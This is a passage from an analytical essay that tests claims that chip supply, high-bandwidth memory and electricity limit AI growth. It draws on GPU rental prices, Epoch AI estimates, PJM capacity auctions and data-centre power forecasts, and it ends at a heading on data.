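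Actual bottleneck forecasts about AI are rarer and usually vaguer. The essay in The Gradient collected several in 2023. It quoted an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that another tenfold increase in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars more hardware and was "not practical". The cost estimate was about right, but the conclusion was wrong. Four companies alone expect to spend about $760 billion on capital projects in 2026, The Korea Times reports, though not all of it on AI. The essay also suggested that progress in chip hardware was starting to slow and repeated a warning about data, but it gave no number that could be used to test either claim. It also gave no date for its broad claim that AI would matter about as much as the internet unless it overcame many obstacles at once.

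Bottleneck believers can point to their forecast that AI would not have a large effect on growth and jobs by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted very rapid AI improvement were right, and asks where the economic disruption is that should have followed. But Todd, who also forecast rapid progress, expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Since both camps predicted this outcome, its likelihood ratio is near 1. It would be strong evidence against a forecast of explosive growth for 2026, but hardly anyone made one.

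Short-term track records may not help much in judging long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their beliefs about risks up to 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

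## Testing the claim that chips and memory are the limit

Claims of a chip shortage are easier to test than most bottleneck claims. Companies rent AI chips by the hour, so rental prices can show when chips are scarce, and Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity manufacturers sell each quarter. These records cover two shortages, one that was severe in 2023 and over by late 2024, and another that began in late 2025 and continues.

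### The parts of a chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Every chip needs all three parts, so the scarcest one limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. Wafer supply for AI therefore had some slack even though TSMC's factories were busy, because the designers could outbid other buyers, such as phone makers. They had almost nobody left to outbid for HBM, so getting more meant waiting for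 new production lines.

The scarcest component changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest component. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and wafers to become a more serious constraint as new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

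### The claim in numbers

The claim to test is that AI companies will want more chips than they can get until at least the end of 2027, and that HBM sets how many they get. Its three strengths need different numbers, and these thresholds are only illustrative:

- Limit: in the last quarter of 2028, manufacturers sell at most 10 per cent more AI computing capacity than a year earlier, although rents have risen.
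- Delay: capacity sold grows less than twofold during 2027, against 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while memory makers are sold out, and it returns to the old trend line by the end of 2030.
- Cost: a one-year contract for an H100, Nvidia's chip from 2022, still costs more than $2 an hour at the end of 2027.

If rents fall below $1.70 while sales keep growing, supply has overtaken demand and chips have slack.

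### What a four-year-old chip rents for

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent out or use AI chips. The table gives its hourly prices for renting one H100, from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of prices. "On demand" means renting without a long contract, and the composite combines many kinds of price into one number.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite |
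|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | no figure | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | no figure |

The first shortage ended quickly. Willison (2024) summarises an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the hosting company Featherless, which found that chip rents had dropped from $8 to $2 an hour. Companies that had reserved too many chips were reselling the unused time, and fewer start-ups were training large models from scratch. Chip sales were meanwhile growing very fast, so supply had overtaken demand.

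The second shortage appeared first in contract prices. The midpoint of the range for one-year contracts rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that the H100 rate rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn Data figures in October to put the H100 rate 35 per cent above its January level and the rate for its 2024 successor, the H200, 160 per cent above its own.

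If newer chips are plentiful, older ones should get cheaper to rent. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much computing per dollar of purchase price as the H100. If anyone could buy GB300s freely, an H100 that rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 should now rent for about $1.30. Many people expected such a fall. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that once the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, became plentiful, running H100s in data centres short of power would be "untenable at any rental price". A rise in H100 rents is quite likely if chips are scarce and very unlikely if they are plentiful. If those probabilities are 50 and 5 per cent, a rise has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of scarcity.

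The rise in chip rents could exaggerate the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers who refuse to give up chips they have rented, and rental companies that order hardware early because they expect prices to rise. Both habits make chips scarcer for everyone else, and after 2023 similar hoarding ended with a large number of reserved chips returning to the market. The rent on an installed chip also pays for the building and electricity, so it partly reflects a shortage of power.

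### Why the price indexes disagree

Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's contract price rose 38 per cent while its composite price fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, which often leave their posted prices unchanged for months. On-demand prices are set the same way. They stayed in a range of $2.20 to $3.00 for four months, and then there was nothing left to rent. A forecaster who looked only at the on-demand price would have missed the shortage, just as subsidised electricity prices can hide a shortage in countries that have power cuts.

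Ornn's prices moved the other way at first. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for the H100 and the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, fell to about 23 per cent below their January level during the first quarter, and that H100 rents began to rise only in May. Contract prices led short-term prices by several months in this episode. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that posted prices lag, and is evidence against the investor Tunguz's view that the short-term market leads contract prices.

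News reports based on the same Ornn data also differ. iXBT has the H100 up 54 per cent since January and the H200 up 143 per cent, while Asianet has them up 35 and 160 per cent. Asianet uses 143 per cent in a different comparison, where rents were 9 to 143 per cent above what a chip losing value evenly over six years would earn. One of the two outlets has probably mixed up the measures.

A forecaster should name one index and one contract length in advance. The one-year contract is a good choice because contracts make up most of the rental market by value. SemiAnalysis sells data about this market and helps AI companies find chips, so it benefits from interest in the shortage. A second source is therefore worth having.

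### Growing fast and still scarce

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. According to its *AI chip sales*, most of these estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

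The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An input can grow this fast and still be the bottleneck if users would take more of it. Suppose customers had wanted four times as much capacity as the year before at unchanged prices. Rents would then have to rise until customers wanted 35 per cent less than that. If each 1 per cent rise in rents cuts use by 1 per cent, rents would have to rise by 54 per cent. If it cuts use by only half a per cent, they would have to rise by 137 per cent.

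Demand grew faster than the supply of chips in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter, while chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year rise only about 26 per cent a quarter. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Chip rents rose even though capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the same year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

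### The memory shortage of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components between early 2024 and late 2025. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. Part of the reason is that each chip now carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200.

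The shortage spread to ordinary memory, because the same three companies make both kinds and shifted production towards memory for AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some rental companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. The memory shortage therefore pushed up H100 rents by keeping new machines off the market.

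Buyers outside the largest companies also pay more. *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, in the New Indian Express, reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and is now listed at $16,000. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay tight through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. This suggests that they place a high value on the HBM they cannot get, and that more spending can increase the supply, given time.

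### How users responded

By March 2026 rental companies were rationing chips. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 chips, a small order, and half the companies it asked had none available. Some large providers stopped renting out single servers, and some Amazon customers paid $14 an hour for a B200 that Amazon could take back at short notice. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, as one would expect if chips were the bottleneck, although a booking does not prove that the customer will use the chips.

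Some companies avoid Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much. These ratios overstate the advantage of custom chips, because the cost of a TPU is what Google pays its suppliers, while the cost of an H100 includes Nvidia's profit. The computing capacity of TPUs shipped through Google's partner Broadcom still doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But TPUs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so companies that design their own chips still face the memory shortage.

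Users can also switch to models that need less computing. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that between March and July 2026, Chinese open models went from a small fraction to over half of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's revenue per unit of text fell by about 60 per cent. This is weak evidence of a computing shortage, because customers would also switch if the cheap models had become good enough.

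The intensity signal, a shift towards uses that need little computing, did not appear in early 2026. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation and teams of AI agents, which all need a lot of computing, as the main sources of new demand. Either the shortage was not severe enough to discourage these uses, or they were so valuable that customers paid the higher price. SemiAnalysis favours the second explanation and argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, though it relies largely on its own experience as an enthusiastic user.

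### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are close to a natural experiment because they cut supply for political reasons while Chinese demand kept growing.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The $2.2 million difference is a rough measure of what the buyer would lose without the rack. Chinese companies will get up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, while demand is well over 5 million.

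Chinese computing capacity has grown all the same. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, so their capacity a little more than doubled each year. Those figures exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Developers also rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and have bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards this year.

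The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Yet on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six or seven months behind the best closed models. So a severe shortage of chips seems to have set Chinese developers back by months. The same shortage might set a leading laboratory back further, because followers can learn from leaders' published research and model outputs.

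A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chip rental by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reports, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. Forecasters can use the rule to test whether chips are the bottleneck. If they are and the rule works, the lag on Epoch AI's index should widen to about a year by the end of 2027. If the lag stays at six or seven months, forecasters should check Chinese computing capacity before concluding that chips matter little, because developers may have found another way to get them.

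### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, examined whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
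|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency, the time signals take to pass through a model, limits how many training steps fit into a few months. Epoch AI concluded that the 10,000-fold run was feasible and that electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

The chip estimate starts from the number of advanced wafers that TSMC and its rivals could produce by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that a fifth of these would be used for AI chips, one company would own 10 to 40 per cent of the chips, and it would use about 80 per cent of its share for training. The middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

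That 100 million is one company's share, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the world's stock of chips. If the company owns a fifth of the world's chips and trains on four-fifths of them, 100 million implies about 600 million worldwide. China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were about a tenth of the total, so the world had about 20 million. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would pass 600 million in mid-2029, or at the end of 2030 if growth slowed to twofold a year. Chip supply is therefore on or slightly ahead of Epoch AI's middle projection.

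Epoch AI also correctly identified packaging and HBM as the tightest parts of the supply chain. In 2024, TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60 per cent a year, which would have meant about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The actual figure was around 70,000. Epoch AI's forecast covered chip supply in much more detail than chip prices, so it gave little warning of the price rises of 2026.

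### Limit, delay or cost

The evidence contradicts the claim that chips and memory are the limit this decade. Chip sales are still growing 2.5-fold a year, and producers have relieved one shortage after another. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips until 2030, they would provide about ten times as much computing as its main projection. Growth at the present rate would use up that tenfold reserve in two and a half years. Unless manufacturers build factories faster, sales growth will probably have to slow in the early 2030s, though output would still rise.

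The delay claim is partly right. An H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, when the normal price without a shortage would be $1.30. If each 1 per cent rise in price cuts use by 0.5 to 1 per cent, customers would have used 35 to 80 per cent more computing at the lower price. Manufacturers that double their output every nine months add that much in four to eight months. This estimate is rough and may be low, because rents do not reflect customers who found nothing to rent. The delay may also lengthen. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that AI companies could once expand by renting existing chips, but now have to wait for new data centres and chip factories.

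The cost claim has the strongest support. Contract rents, memory prices and workstation card prices have all risen steeply, and with memory short through 2027, rents will probably stay above $2 until then. But the 2023 shortage had become a surplus by October 2024, and memory makers are now expanding with their customers' money. Anyone forecasting a chip shortage in 2030 has to explain why that expansion won't be enough.

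## Testing the claim that electricity is the limit

In 2024 Epoch AI said that electricity would probably be the first constraint to stop the growth of training runs. But people use "power shortage" for four different problems. Power stations may produce too little electricity. A region may have plenty of electricity while a new data centre waits years for a grid connection. Manufacturers may have sold out of gas turbines or electrical transformers. Or officials may refuse a permit, often because residents object.

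| What is missing | Indicator | Reading if there is slack |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Spare capacity at the hour of highest demand | At or above the grid operator's target |
| Grid connection | Years from request to connection | No longer than construction takes |
| Equipment | Manufacturers' delivery times | Short enough to order after a permit arrives |
| Permits | Funded projects that officials or courts stop | Few or none |

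Grid connections and electrical equipment are both in short supply in the United States. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the wait for a connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines three to four years ahead, and buyers of on-site generators pay 10 to 15 per cent up front to hold a place in the queue. Hitachi Energy announced a new American plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

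The effect of local opposition is harder to measure. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* cites a count of $156 billion in American projects that local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed in 2025. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed bans on new data centres, but mostly in states where developers were building few. Maine's legislature passed a ban, which the governor vetoed, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data centres there.

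### Projected and measured demand

Gigawatts measure how fast a data centre uses electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total it has used. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

| Projection | Area | Latest estimate of actual use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency (IEA), April 2025 | World | not given here | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
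| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | US | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, June 2026 | US | 192 TWh in 2024 | 464 TWh in 2028, 649 TWh (521–843) in 2030 |

Data centres' electricity consumption is on the path the IEA projected. It grew 17 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and would need to grow only 14 per cent a year from here to reach 950 TWh in 2030. That is almost exactly the total the agency projected in 2025 in *Energy demand from AI*. But the agency thinks shortages have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely.

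The American projections differ more. In the second Berkeley study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of servers shipped by the power each one draws, without modelling whether the grid could supply them. Their 649 TWh is therefore close to an estimate of what the chips would use if owners could plug them all in. If actual use falls short of it, the cause could be scarce power, but it could also be that fewer chips arrived. Between editions of the data the team bought, analysts cut their forecast of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, partly because each new chip is more powerful. The 2030 figure also depends on assumptions about how servers run. It rises by a fifth if AI servers that answer users' requests are busy 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, and draw 30 per cent of full power when idle instead of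 20.

In 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the Berkeley figure. Forecasts of total American consumption differ even more. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects growth of a little over 420 TWh in five years. Smith and colleagues expect data centres alone to add 457 TWh in six years, and the industry forecast they compare this with implies another 926 TWh from everything else. A forecaster who takes data-centre demand from one source and total demand from the other will get a meaningless figure for data centres' share of the total.

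No American agency measures what data centres use. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 of the largest sites used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026). That is well under half of Berkeley's figure for 2024, but the team left out smaller sites and large ones it could not verify. It also worked from each building's power capacity, so its result is an estimate too. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* compares the team's 15.5 per cent for Virginia with figures from Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, which show that 28 per cent of its Virginia sales last year went to data centres. Utilities bill their customers, so their sales records are a better test of a claim about a particular date than any national estimate. The 1999 prediction about the internet showed that a forecast depends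 above all on a sound starting figure.

### What electricity is worth to an AI company

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 0.7 kilowatts. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips account for about 40 per cent of a leading AI data centre's peak power, so each H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts including cooling, networking and everything else. At an assumed price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 17.5 cents an hour. The chip rents for about $2.35 an hour, so electricity is about 7 per cent of the rent.

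Electricity is probably a smaller share of the price for newer chips. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws up to 142 kilowatts. Adding a fifth for cooling gives about 2.4 kilowatts a chip, which costs 24 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. If those chips draw as much power as GB300s, electricity is 2 per cent of the price.

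A company renting out H100s could pay up to $1.34 per kilowatt-hour before its electricity bill equalled its rental income. An aluminium smelter needs about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so at an assumed aluminium price of $3,000 a tonne, it could pay at most 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, even with no other costs. AI companies can outbid almost any other large user, and expensive electricity would close smelters long before it closed data centres.

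One megawatt runs about 570 H100s, which earn $11.8 million a year in rent. Most of that rent normally pays for the chips, but an owner who has already bought the chips and can't connect them to power loses nearly all of it. A year's electricity for the same megawatt costs about $0.9 million, so the price of electricity is a poor measure of how much AI companies want more of it.

### The price cap in PJM

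PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area that includes the data centres of northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in a future year and big users can offer to cut their demand. The price is in dollars per megawatt of promised capacity per day. PJM agreed a price cap with state governors and the federal regulator for the last three auctions. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) estimates what the price would have been without the cap.

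| Year of supply | Auction price | PJM's estimate without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no such cap |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no such cap |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

Because the auction price was at its cap, it did not show that scarcity was still getting worse in 2026. Without the cap, the price would have risen by 43 per cent over the last two auctions, and in the Chicago area it would have reached $776.69. When a price is at its cap, forecasters have to look at quantities. The July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. Reserves will be 14.7 per cent above peak demand, below the target of 20 per cent. PJM says this raises the risk of outages but does not necessarily mean that any will occur.

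The cap did little to reduce supply in that auction. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the auction bought only 77 megawatts more, for an extra $13.3 billion. But the simulation reused the offers that sellers had made knowing about the cap, and the real auction took place only 23 months before the supply was due, too late for most new power stations. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment.

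Even the uncapped price of $554.72 a day for a megawatt of capacity would not deter a data centre, because it comes to about $200,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of what the H100s would earn. The price is a heavier burden for other customers. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 38 per cent of the July auction's $16.4 billion to data centres, though that figure was preliminary.

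The shortfall also depends on a forecast of demand. PJM planned an emergency purchase to cover the missing 6,831 megawatts. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts, according to analysts quoted in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Most of the shortage may therefore have consisted of data centres that nobody was going to build by 2028. The utilities could also have cut their forecasts because developers cannot get connected in time, in which case the generation shortfall shrank because connections were still in short supply. PJM's next auction, due in December 2026, would use newer forecasts, but consumer advocates have asked the regulator to postpone it, according to *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026).

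### Idle chips or empty buildings

Chips sitting in storage suggest that electricity is scarce, while half-empty data centers suggest that chips are. If electricity is the scarcer of the two, we would also expect companies to retire old chips early, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. For example, if a new chip does twice as much work per kilowatt as an H100, an operator with no spare power could double its income per megawatt by replacing its H100s. If chips are scarcer, owners will keep old ones running.

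Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Business Insider report on internal Amazon emails. Amazon expected to receive $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that, before the sites were ready. Some sites had floor space but no electricity, and at least one team had no clear plan for moving its racks out of storage. Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware near where it will be installed is good practice.

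At an assumed $4 million a rack, Amazon's $5 billion August delivery was 1,250 racks. They draw about 180 megawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 8.5 gigawatts that American data centres added in 2025. Ed Zitron, a critic of AI spending, estimates that companies have between $200 billion and $300 billion of chips in storage or without power. At the same price per rack, those chips would need 7 to 11 gigawatts, roughly as much as American data centres added in 2025. Amazon's emails fall far short of supporting his estimate.

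The rise in H100 rents suggests that owners have not retired their old chips early. The Hindustan Times article also quotes an analyst at SemiAnalysis who said in the spring that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. This is good evidence that chips were scarce, but weaker evidence that electricity was plentiful. GB300 racks need liquid cooling, so an operator can't simply install them in an older hall and may keep its H100s there even when electricity is short.

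Higher H100 rents and rationing by AI companies, such as Anthropic's limits on use at busy times, could result from a shortage of either electricity or chips. The prices of hardware that hasn't been installed yet are more informative. Memory and workstation cards became much more expensive in 2026, which would be odd if buyers already had more chips than they could power.

Rough likelihood ratios put electricity and chips close to even as the main constraint. If stored racks of the kind Amazon described are 50 per cent likely when electricity is the main constraint and 20 per cent likely when chips are, the ratio is 2.5 in favour of electricity. The second figure allows for companies buying early when chips are hard to get. If rising memory prices alongside H100s still in service are 30 per cent likely under an electricity shortage and 80 per cent likely under a chip shortage, the ratio is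 0.375, and the product of the two ratios is 0.94. Both constraints were probably binding, in different places. Chips stored beside a site without power also worsen the chip shortage for a company that has power to spare.

### Ways round the grid

A company that generates its own electricity can avoid waiting for a grid connection. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a count by the research firm Cleanview in which a third of planned American data centres would do this, mostly with gas. According to the IEA, satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

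On-site power is expensive because a data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators. The IEA calculates that the operator has to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. If this doubled the cost of electricity, a megawatt of H100s would cost another $0.9 million a year to run, but opening a year earlier would bring in $11.8 million, so even very costly electricity is worth buying for an operator who already has the chips.

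Turbines are also scarce, because orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and on-site plants still need fuel and permits. Oracle's campus in New Mexico ran into both problems. The estimated emissions from its two planned gas plants were too close to a legal threshold, so in April 2026 Oracle withdrew them and applied to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and pollute much less. The fuel cells needed the same new pipeline as the gas plants, but the state refused to let it cross public land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it in 2029.

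Data centres can also use their grid connections more fully. Smith and colleagues estimate that operators use only about half the capacity, partly because they keep so much in reserve. At that rate, American data centres will need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030. If operators used 60 per cent, they would need about 123, a reduction about three times the size of all American additions in 2025. In its announcement of the July auction, PJM (2026) says it is developing rules that would let large users connect sooner if they agree to cut back when the grid is short of power.

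Developers can also build elsewhere. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts little tightening in Texas and Georgia, where utilities plan many new power stations. It forecasts reliability problems in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets, which may have to turn some data centres away. Developers who move may still face other shortages. One Amazon manager told staff that western Texas has so few plumbers and electricians that the company would have to build housing for them.

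### Delayed projects and phantom ones

In early 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the year's planned data centres would be late or cancelled. The figure comes from the data firm Sightline Climate (2026), which found that 30 to 50 per cent of the world capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open before the end of the year. It counted at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that only 5 gigawatts of this was under construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures in April, and within days other outlets were reporting the delays as cancellations.

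Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline counts too many announcements by inexperienced developers and too few building sites. By their count, two large technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their own forecast of what the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 per cent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to criticize rivals, but its argument about announcements is sound. A developer can announce a gigawatt without having land, a customer or equipment, and such a project would not have opened in 2026 anyway.

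Goldman Sachs's "50 per cent", which The Week and others repeated, is also about delay. In May its analysts estimated that about 60 per cent of the capacity due within a year would open on time, and about half of the capacity due within two years. Historically, 72 per cent has opened on time. Sightline's records for 2025 are close to that historical share, with 26 per cent of 110 projects late. Goldman Sachs names shortages of supplies and workers as the most common causes, so electricity may have little to do with much of the delay.

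Capacity has kept growing despite the late projects. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026) reports that in October Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of American data center capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5, to 90. These figures imply that about 26 gigawatts will be added in 2027, so the 5-gigawatt cut equals two to three months of building at that rate.

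Queues for grid connections are an even worse measure of demand than announcements. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85, and data centres made up at least 87 per cent of them. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand, which leaves less than 50 gigawatts of data centres that someone may build. Developers apply in several regions and then build only at the best site, and many ask for larger connections than they will use at first. Applying used to cost little, but Texas now requires proof that the applicant controls the land, a study fee of at least $100,000 and agreement to cut demand in emergencies, and speculative requests have slowed. A long queue is still a sign that genuine applicants may have to wait, because engineers have to study the phantom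 requests too.

### Which years and which places

The evidence gives almost no support to the claim that electricity is the limit. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, and their operators can pay many times the present price. Electricity could stop growth permanently only if regulators everywhere refused new supply at any price. A reasonable estimate of the probability that electricity will hold growth in world capacity below 5 per cent between 2030 and 2033 is 1 or 2 per cent.

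Grid connections are delaying projects in parts of the United States, and the evidence is strongest for PJM's region. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that data centres account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of peak demand growth in PJM's 2025 forecast for 2024 to 2030. PJM has proposed to study new data centres and new power stations together within 12 months, but it expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the process can do little before 2029. Equipment makers' new factories should also open around then. Connections will therefore probably delay some projects in the region by a year or more until about 2029, while Texas and Georgia should have fewer problems at least through 2027.

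Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) reports a more pessimistic view from Samantha Dart, a Goldman Sachs analyst, who expects almost all American grids to lack critical spare capacity by 2030. Even so, the delay claim set out earlier looks unlikely, with a probability of about 10 per cent. It holds that the world will have less than 180 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2030, mainly because finished sites lack connections. Consumption is on course for the IEA's projection of about 240 gigawatts, and one region's queue is too small to cause a worldwide shortfall of 60 gigawatts.

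AI companies already pay extra for spare generators, deposits and faster connections, and PJM's other customers pay through the capacity price. But the cost claim set out earlier would hold only if 30 per cent of the American capacity that opens in 2028 ran mainly on its own generators. The IEA's 15 to 27 gigawatts would be about 14 to 26 per cent of the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues expect data centres to add between 2024 and 2030. Developers' plans exceed 30 per cent, but only a fifth of the on-site gas projects have started, so the claim has perhaps a one in four chance of coming true.

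## Testing the claim that data is the limit

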